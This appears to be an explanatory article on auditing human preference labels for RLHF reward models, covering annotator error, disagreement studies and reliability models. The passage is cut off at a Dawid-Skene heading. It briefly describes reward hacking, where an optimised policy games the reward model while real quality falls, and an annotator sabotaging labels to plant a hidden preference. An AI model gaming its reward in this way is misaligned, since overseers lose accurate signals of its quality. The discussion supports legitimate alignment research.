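# Auditing human preference labels for reward models: annotator reliability models and gradient-based attribution

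## What is a preference label, and what would make one wrong?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator, usually a paid contractor, prefers. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. They then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. A reward model may train on from ten thousand to more than a million comparisons.

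Developers rely on preference labels mostly where no answer key exists. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about a goldfish. No test settles which is better, though most readers will readily pick one. This means there is no answer key for checking the label either. Lambert calls the chain from annotators' instructions to data to model behaviour an "unaudited gap". Auditing preference data means finding the wrong labels in that chain, or the people who produced them.

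### From the annotator's screen to the policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early data collection in unusual detail. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn they saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The interface also recorded how strong the preference was, on a scale that, by Lambert's account, had eight points and no tie. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and ignored strength in the rest, so a modest preference and an overwhelming one carry the same weight in training. According to Anthropic's notes on the released files, each line holds only a pair of texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected".

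The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. To turn comparisons into numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\Delta$ is the margin, the difference between the two scores. Only the difference counts: adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so scores for different prompts are not comparable. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the total loss over all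 comparisons small, where the loss for one comparison is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

with a natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the better response 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. With the correct label the margin is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Flip the label and the margin becomes −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The flipped label also pulls harder. The slope of the loss, which sets how far one training step moves the scores, has size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and that is 0.82 for the flipped label against 0.18 for the correct one. So a single wrong label, on a comparison the model already has right, pushes about four and a half times as hard as a right one.

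A surprising label is not necessarily wrong. When two responses' scores differ by 1.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 18% of annotators will choose the lower-scoring one. An auditor who flags every high-loss label will therefore flag some ordinary minority opinions.

Next comes the policy, which is the standard name for the language model under optimisation. The simplest method, best-of-N, involves no further training: draw N responses from the model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model and maximise

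$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved. For best-of-N the divergence has a formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Choosing the best of 16 responses costs about 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and choosing the best of 60,000 costs about 10.

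The KL penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which an optimised policy keeps scoring higher on the reward model while the quality people wanted stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against them. The policies' gold scores rose, peaked and then declined. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add that how far a policy can usefully diverge grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

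In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. None of their labels was wrong, yet reward hacking still appeared. Auditing labels can therefore, at best, remove the part of reward hacking that bad labels add.

### Five reasons a label can miss what the designer wanted

From here on, a label error means a label that the annotator would withdraw after carefully reviewing it under the same instructions. Each of the five cases below except legitimate disagreement can produce such an error.

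The simplest case of a wrong label is a random slip. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RE-PO* that ordinary training gives an accidental misclick the same weight as a deliberate judgement. Such a slip is easy to make in Anthropic's second task, red teaming, where workers try to provoke bad behaviour and click the more harmful response. A worker used to the helpfulness task might click the better response out of habit on one item, which would reverse that label but leave the worker's other labels unaffected.

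Annotators who lack expertise make errors that feel to them like good judgement. Suppose a prompt asks what a p-value is. One response explains it correctly but a little awkwardly, and the other says, fluently but wrongly, that it is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. An annotator without statistical training picks the fluent one. Careful review would expose this error only if it included looking things up, which most annotation doesn't. Bai and colleagues, for example, did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with dead web links. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) filtered prompts containing code out of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset because their annotators could not judge code.

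Systematic biases are errors that go in the same direction across many comparisons. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) studies two of them, a preference for longer responses regardless of content and a preference for responses that flatter the user or agree with them. For example, an annotator with an hourly quota might skim the responses and pick the longer one whenever both look competent. If one model answers whether a tomato is a fruit in two correct sentences and another takes five padded paragraphs, this annotator picks the padded answer, and does the same on the next prompt. Random mistakes partly cancel out across comparisons, but a reward model can learn a consistent bias like this one.

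Some disagreement between annotators is legitimate, meaning that neither label is wrong. Suppose a parent and a nurse compare two explanations of how vaccines work, one in everyday language and one with the immunology left in. The parent prefers the first and the nurse prefers the second, and each could defend the choice if the instructions ask only for the more helpful response. If the instructions had said "write for a twelve-year-old", the nurse's label would have been a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of disagreement in two datasets into ten categories, including verbosity, format, underspecified prompts and outright errors. The next section covers how often errors are the cause.

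The last case is deliberate sabotage. For example, an annotator might label honestly except when a prompt mentions insomnia, and then choose the response that names a certain brand of supplement. Their overall accuracy might still be excellent. Unlike the careless annotator, this one chooses errors for their effect and has a reason to hide them.

All five look identical in the data because the label is one bit. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a figure that almost any mixture of the five could produce. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes distinguishing some of them by asking annotators again and scoring whether their answers stay the same over time, under a different framing, and with the responses in a different order. It treats inconsistent answers as artefacts of the procedure, and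 answers that are stable but differ between people as preferences. The test is sensible, but an annotator with a stable bias would pass it, and so would a disciplined saboteur. It also requires access to the annotators, whom an auditor working from a released dataset usually cannot reach.

### What an audit produces, and how to judge it

An audit either ranks comparisons from most to least suspect or gives each annotator a reliability score. Gradient-based attribution produces the ranking by estimating each comparison's effect on a trained reward model. Latent-class models produce the scores by inferring error rates from patterns of agreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) computes such a score, from 0 to 1, as the annotator's estimated chance of giving the right label, averaged over the possible right labels.

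Evaluating a detector that ranks labels by suspicion requires knowing which labels are wrong. One way is to introduce errors deliberately, as Min and colleagues did when they flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 comparisons to favour longer responses. This gave them about 984 bad labels and left 14,016 unchanged. The detector flags every label above a chosen threshold of suspicion. Its true positive rate is the share of bad labels it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good labels it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly drawn bad label ranks above a randomly drawn good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

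AUC can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. On the dataset just described, a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of the bad labels with a false positive rate of 20% would flag 787 bad labels and 2,803 good ones, so nearly four in five of the labels it flags would be good. An auditor with the budget to recheck a few hundred comparisons cares more about precision among the top k, the share of the k most suspect items that are bad.

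One can also measure precision on real data, where nobody planted the errors, by asking people to relabel the flagged items. The result means little without the error rate in a random sample for comparison. When Min and colleagues had people recheck comparisons from an unaltered dataset, they judged 47 of the 100 most suspect ones mislabelled, against 13 of a random 100. Relabelling can itself be unreliable, because the new annotators can be biased or have different tastes. A planted error, by contrast, is certain to be an error unless the original label was already wrong, in which case flipping it corrected it.

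Reliability scores are harder to check. In a simulation, the auditor sets each annotator's error rate and can see whether the method recovers it. On real data, researchers tend to use an indirect test because the true error rates are unknown. Huang and colleagues, for example, train a policy using the scores and check whether it wins more head-to-head comparisons. A higher win rate is evidence that the altered training procedure worked better, but it doesn't show whether the annotators with low scores were actually unreliable.

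### Three datasets, and which audits they allow

Most of the evidence comes from three public datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Judgements per comparison | Annotator identities | Form of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | about 162,000 | one | no | choice between two responses |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | four | yes | choice or tie, with strength |
| HelpSteer2 | about 10,700 (about 11,800 with contested items) | three to five | no | separate rating of each response |

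Bai and colleagues describe collecting Anthropic-HH ("helpful and harmless"), which has some 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red teaming. They left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuition, and they spot-checked the workers' writing rather than the agreement between their labels. At one stage roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so one person's habits could affect thousands of comparisons, and the released files don't show who labelled what. A "chosen" label means only that a response was judged better than the alternative. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations in the harmlessness part and judged 43.7% of them harmful. The rejected responses were worse, so those labels are correct as comparisons, and an audit for wrong labels would rightly not flag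 them.

Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and the dataset's files include an identifier for each person. Huang and colleagues count 227 annotators, including domain experts, while Zhang and colleagues report 189, who judged an average of 225 examples each.

In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and an auditor can get a preference by subtracting one response's helpfulness rating from the other's. Wang and colleagues recruited about 1,000 annotators through the contractor Scale AI. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the first three ratings were far apart. Before publication, the contractor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations, including those of people who consistently disagreed with others. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings and restored the contested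 items, so their version is more useful for studying error.

These differences determine which methods can be used. A latent-class model identifies unreliable annotators from their repeated disagreements with others on the same comparisons. Anthropic-HH has only one label per comparison, so it contains no such disagreements. Attribution can still work there because it needs only the comparisons, a trained reward model and a trusted validation set (a small set of comparisons whose labels the auditor accepts as correct).

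HelpSteer2 has repeated labels but no annotator identities, so an auditor can see that annotators disagreed on a comparison, but not whether the same person was repeatedly the outlier. Huang and colleagues work around this by treating each position in the list of ratings as one annotator, which groups about 1,000 people into six pseudo-annotators. They find consistent differences between the positions, but averaging over so many people would hide a single careless annotator.

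In the reverse case, where annotators are identified but each item has only one label, auditors can still estimate reliability. Cao and colleagues compare each annotator's labels with the predictions of the model being trained, and give less weight to annotators who repeatedly disagree with it. But the model learned from those same annotators, so a bias most of them share will look correct.

Even when annotators can be identified, an auditor needs enough labels from each one to estimate their accuracy. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time and the auditor knows the right answer to every comparison. With 75 labels, about the average per annotator in HelpSteer2, the auditor could estimate that annotator's accuracy only to within nine percentage points either way. With 225 labels, as in MultiPref, the margin would be about five points. In practice, auditors also have to infer the right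 answers, so their margins are wider.

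## When annotators disagree, how often is one of them mistaken?

Four annotators judged each MultiPref comparison. Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as divergent if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point gap between the two responses' ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. If each response must also have at least one annotator who significantly prefers it, the figures fall to 11% and 15%. MultiPref therefore has more disagreement under the first criterion, but much of it is mild.

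Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their version weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On MultiPref's five-step scale, a disagreement between two annotators who strongly prefer opposite responses counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement. Kappa is low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

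Zhang and colleagues argue that wrong labels mostly don't explain why annotators disagree. Developers act roughly as if they do when they keep the majority's choice and discard the rest.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging comparisons from each dataset and sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories. One comparison can have several causes.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
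|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | whether safety concerns justify declining | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
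| Comply or refuse | one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | how much a mistake in a response matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts affect more than 75% of it. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, infer from the same figures that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of cases.

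The data don't support that further step. The percentages in each column add up to about 160, so a typical diverging comparison has more than one cause, and a difference in length can influence a disagreement in which someone also made a mistake. The sample is also small, so the 24% for errors has a margin of about eight points either way, even if the percentages rest on 100 comparisons per dataset. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset, their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was a little under 0.6, which is respectable agreement but shows that the coding still involves judgement.

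A bigger problem is that the taxonomy's "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses (hallucinations, degenerate outputs and wrong answers) rather than in the labels. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who prefers that response because they don't realize it is wrong has probably made a label error. An annotator who spots the mistake but still finds the rest of the response more useful has not, yet both cases go in the same category.

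The taxonomy has no category for slips by annotators. If someone meant to click the left response but hit the right one, a researcher reading the comparison would see that one response is longer and has bullet points, and would code the disagreement as verbosity and format. Almost any two responses differ in some such way, so this procedure would almost never identify a misclick. The verbosity category also combines people who want a detailed answer with people who skim both responses and choose the longer one, even though the previous section described the latter behavior as a systematic bias.

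The study shows that in most comparisons where annotators disagreed, the responses differ in a way that could reasonably divide people. That is enough to reject the habit of treating every minority vote as a mistake. To learn how many of those votes were mistakes, someone would have to ask the annotators who cast them.

### Why a split vote can't show who is wrong

Some arithmetic makes the difficulty clearer. Ignore ties, and suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each of four annotators picks the wrong response 12% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four agree is

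$$0.88^4 + 0.12^4 \approx 0.60$$

so about 40% of comparisons have a split vote. Now suppose that nobody ever makes a mistake, but that on 40% of comparisons the four people have different tastes. The split votes are just as common. MultiPref's 39% is compatible with either story and with any mixture of them.

The pattern of splits is of limited help in detecting mistakes. If four annotators each erred independently on 12% of comparisons, most splits would be three against one, and only about 7% of all comparisons would end two against two. A much higher share of even splits could rule out independent errors at that rate, but not error in general, because mistakes cluster on hard comparisons. If half of all readers fall for a fluent wrong answer, the vote on it will often be two against two even though one response is plainly better.

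Unanimous labels can also be wrong, for example if all four annotators skim the responses and choose the longer one.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read while labelling preferences. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. The first result fits the idea that some disagreement comes from hasty reading. The second suggests that people also disagree on comparisons they find hard to decide, even when they read carefully. Neither result shows which annotator in a split vote was mistaken.

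### Asking annotators to review their own labels

A label error is a label that the annotator would withdraw on careful review, so the obvious way to test for errors is to have annotators carefully review their labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI* for natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

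Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of statements and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. Annotators could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

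In one pair, the first statement says that the price of a newspaper preprint might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted their reasoning. Another chose entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but on review all four rejected it, including its author. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator also withdrew the label, although two of the other three thought the explanation made sense.

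The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). Of the 878 distinct labels in the dataset, 129 (15%) failed the test and count as errors. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the withdrawn explanations, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The researchers also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. Since only 129 labels fail the strict test, that count must include pairs in which someone rejected an explanation but the label passed because of someone else's explanation.

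Error and legitimate variation were therefore both common, often on the same pair. Removing the errors that annotators admitted raised agreement, but much disagreement remained, and each pair still had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one annotator defended.

These data also allow a test of whether disagreement reveals error. The researchers ranked labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them, fewest first. Of the top 100, 42 were errors, nearly three times the 15 expected from random selection. Being outvoted is therefore evidence of a mistake, but the other 58 labels survived review, so deleting all 100 would have removed more defensible labels than bad ones. Ranking by how many explanations the other annotators had accepted did slightly better, with 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4, which was given the explanations, found 46. Methods that track how easily a model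 learns each label during training found only 18 to 24, but using one of these training-based scores to break ties in the vote count gave the best overall ranking.

Later work on the same data suggests the disagreement has a pattern. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one annotator used neutral more than the others while another used contradiction most, and that pairwise kappa was only 0.31 to 0.41. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the sources of variation statistically and finds that stable personal tendencies, and pairs of annotators who consistently agree or disagree with each other, matter more than ambiguous items alone. Random slips would not produce these patterns, but a consistent misreading of the instructions would, so stability alone doesn't make a label legitimate.

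At least part of this design carries over to preference data. A developer could ask annotators to write a sentence explaining each choice and to review those sentences a month later, which would catch many misclicks and misreadings. But the 15% figure does not carry over, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested their method on only one task and drew their 500 pairs from a collection that another team had built from items with conflicting labels. Their annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, were also probably more careful than a typical contractor.

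The test is also weaker for preferences. In language inference, an explanation can fail because the conclusion doesn't follow. But "I chose this one because it was shorter" is hard to reject as an explanation of a preference. So is "I chose this one because it was more thorough", even when the annotator simply picks long responses. Review would mostly catch labels that the annotators themselves can recognize as mistakes. It may also count some valid labels as errors, because annotators who read three other people's explanations might give up a defensible minority view.

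### Asking the same person twice

Another approach is to check whether the same person is consistent. If someone prefers response A on Monday and response B on Thursday, with nothing changed in between, differences in taste between people can't explain the switch.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly swap what a person chose and see whether the person notices. Fifty online workers each made 20 choices between pairs of responses from Anthropic-HH. After some of the choices, they saw the response they had picked on a new page and had to explain why it was better. On four trials, the page showed the response they had rejected instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, the figure was 87%.

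In 42 of the undetected swaps, participants gave reasons that fitted the response they had not chosen. One person had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, was then shown a confused answer saying that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for its "specific and accurate information". In 69 cases, the reasons fitted the participant's original choice, even though the other response was on the screen. Another 71 explanations were too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). So in more than a third of the undetected swaps, participants seem to have retained something of their real choice. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and paid workers may well keep quiet about what looks like a website glitch.

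Participants chose with both responses in view, and their labels were recorded before the swap, so failing to notice it doesn't show that the first choice was wrong. The 91% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are arbitrary. Participants saw only one response on the explanation page, with no reminder of the other, whereas many annotation tools keep both on screen. Wu also used language models to decide whether an explanation counted as an objection and which response it described, although he reports checking the second judgement manually.

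The experiment does weaken the case for using explanations to audit labels. If people can write a fluent justification for a response they rejected a moment earlier, an explanation written straight after a misclick may justify the misclick. The language inference study waited a month and asked people to judge an old explanation instead of writing a new one, and both choices look like sensible precautions against this.

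In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had happened to judge the same thing more than once in PRISM, an existing dataset of chatbot responses scored on a scale up to 100. In 136 of 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then kept only the cases where the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, which left 44, with an average difference of 35 points.

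These 44 cases were sorted by hand. Twenty-five were classed as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report. For example, one annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were classed as "constructed preferences", formed on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. An evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and unhelpful on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task. In one of these, the same person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

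Some people undoubtedly give very different scores to identical text, but the explanations are much less certain. The researchers could not see what annotators were thinking, and their coding criteria partly determined the result. One criterion was whether people could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. The researchers judged that this was implausible for greetings, so they coded all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Inattention would explain many of these cases equally well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, but an annotator can pass a check and still rush through a greeting.

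The 44 cases also cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Inconsistent scores may not mean inconsistent comparisons, since an annotator whose scores drift upwards over an afternoon might rank every pair of responses the same way throughout.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details, has the cleanest measurement of repeatability but also the smallest sample. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had originally called one response "much" better, and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better.

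The 68% corresponds to a rough error rate of 20% per label, assuming that each person has a settled preference about every pair and departs from it by accident with the same probability in each session. Both labels would then match the settled preference 64% of the time and both would depart from it 4% of the time, for a total of 68%. The true error rate could be lower, because participants were allowed to answer "about the same", and someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie counts as inconsistent. It could also be quite different in either direction, given ten people and 75 comparisons. Some participants may also have changed their minds, in which case neither label was an error.

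If a typical annotator agrees with their own earlier choice only 68% of the time, barely more often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers (63%), then most disagreement between two people might come from each person's own inconsistency, with little left for stable differences in taste. The two figures come from different tasks and different annotators, so the difference between them proves nothing. Having annotators repeat a few hundred comparisons within one large dataset would give comparable figures, and would do more to answer the question than another taxonomy of the causes of disagreement.

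### Noise, values, or answers formed on the spot

Researchers who have seen much the same evidence draw three different conclusions about what developers should do with it.

Some researchers want cleaner labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, says that mixing comparisons that express opposite preferences led early versions to learn spurious cues such as text format. Models trained on verified data with clear guidelines scored better on every benchmark the developers used. The report also acknowledges that even trained annotators could not confidently decide some comparisons, and that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined". The practical argument for cleaner labels is fairly good, since a reward model that outputs one number per response can't satisfy two opposed groups at once. However, the benchmarks favour this approach, because the report says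 the comparisons in several test sets have a strong preference signal, so a model can't lose points on them for ignoring a reasonable minority.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to distinguish annotation error from legitimate disagreement. It counts logical inconsistency in the preference data as error, and differences of judgement that keep the basic order of the two responses as legitimate disagreement. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't seem to allow for cases like the parent and the nurse in the previous section, who rank two explanations of vaccines in opposite orders and are both right.

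Other researchers want to preserve disagreement. Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Xu and colleagues argue that variation deserves protection because it expresses the plurality of human values, and not only because it might improve a model. They accept that annotators also misclick and misread instructions, and that these errors remain hard to distinguish from real differences of view in practice. They mostly recommend changes to data collection: recruiting annotators who reflect the population the model will serve, publishing each person's labels, and asking for ratings or descriptions as well as comparisons. Auditors could use such data whatever their view of disagreement.

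*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for this view from Malaysia. The study had twenty participants, and three of them judged each of 107 prompts. They marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, and could accept all of them or none. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the approval of at least two judges. The country's date of independence is a good example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963 when the Federation joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but a forced choice between them would have marked one as worse.

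The 79% is unsurprising given that participants accepted 65% of all responses. If three people accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. The figure therefore reflects how easily participants were satisfied and is not evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, for which Chua and colleagues rely on the written justifications. It does show that people often find more than one response acceptable. An annotator comparing two acceptable responses still has to pick one, so the resulting label may be neither a mistake nor a strong preference.

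Ghafouri and colleagues argue, against both camps, that developers should check whether a label expresses a preference at all before deciding whose preferences to keep. Their main evidence that this matters comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these repeat judgements. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

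The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so filtering for reliability changed which values the data reflected. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent answers bias the result towards permissiveness. But part of the effect may arise because a person who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, the filter would favour strict annotators whether or not their judgements were better, and would remove some people with moderate views. Models that estimate annotators' reliability from agreement similarly risk underrating people whose views are in the minority.

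The three positions conflict less than their advocates suggest, because each fits some comparisons well. A wrong click is noise, while the parent and the nurse have different preferences that are worth keeping. Someone asked to grade "Hi there!" may have no preference at all. The main dispute is over how common each case is, and the retest evidence that could settle it so far covers ten people and 75 comparisons.

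### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Preserving disagreement still requires a reward model that can represent it. A Bradley-Terry model can't do this well, because it can represent a divided vote only as a small margin, which is also how it represents two equally good responses. In practice, the margin for divided votes often isn't even small. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models preferred one response about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than just the majority's.

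Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread as well as an average. It treats the reward that different people would assign to response A as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and does the same for response B. The difference between the two rewards then follows

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\, s_A s_B\right)$$

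where $\rho$ is a correlation that allows for people judging similar responses similarly. During training, a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 for a slight preference for A, and anything larger for a significant preference, with the same cut-offs on the other side for B. The model learns to match its predicted proportions of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences to those of the actual annotators.

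Two comparisons can have the same average difference of 0.2 but different spreads. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that about 65% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will feel strongly. If it is 2, the model predicts that 26% will significantly prefer A and 20% B. A developer might ignore the first comparison and would want to know about the second, but a Bradley-Terry model could give both the same near-zero margin.

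Zhang and colleagues tested how well a distributional reward model separates comparisons with strong preferences on both sides from comparisons with high agreement. Ordinary reward models, judged by how small their margins were, had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The distributional model reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual annotators' choices as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model did. A variant that predicts the full distribution of ratings from one to five reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. All three figures improve on ordinary reward models but are closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. They may be good enough for choosing which comparisons to send to more annotators, but certainly not for deleting any.

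Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that labels recording only which response won can't determine the spread. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten doesn't change the predicted chance that A beats B, so both versions fit the data equally well. (Strength labels with fixed cut-offs, as in Zhang and colleagues' training, do determine the scale.) Fang, Han and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, each recording whether the response's quality exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that a response passes the lower one with probability 84% and the upper one with probability 50%. The mean must then be 1, since half the distribution lies above it, and the standard deviation must be 2, since 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation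 below its mean.

Fang and colleagues report that these extra labels improved both reward models and policies on four datasets with divided preferences. But they took the labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, because existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels from people. The spread that their model learns therefore depends partly on other models' ratings.

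Neither method distinguishes an annotator who disagrees from one who made a mistake. If three annotators prefer A and the fourth clicks B by accident, the model is trained on the same three-to-one vote that real disagreement would produce, and learns the same spread. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the variation comes from annotators contradicting themselves and subtracting it. The calculation would be simple, but it requires the same annotators to judge the same items again, and widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments.

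## How does a latent-class model work out which annotators are reliable?

A latent-class model can estimate each annotator's error rate without an answer key because it treats the correct labels as unknown and infers them together with the error rates. It uses each annotator's labels on hundreds of comparisons, since a single split vote can't show who made a mistake.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard version of the latent-class model for medical records, where several clinicians may record the same facts about a patient and the true response is unknown. Preference data has the same structure, with comparisons in place of patients and annotators in place of clinicians.

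### The Dawid-Skene model

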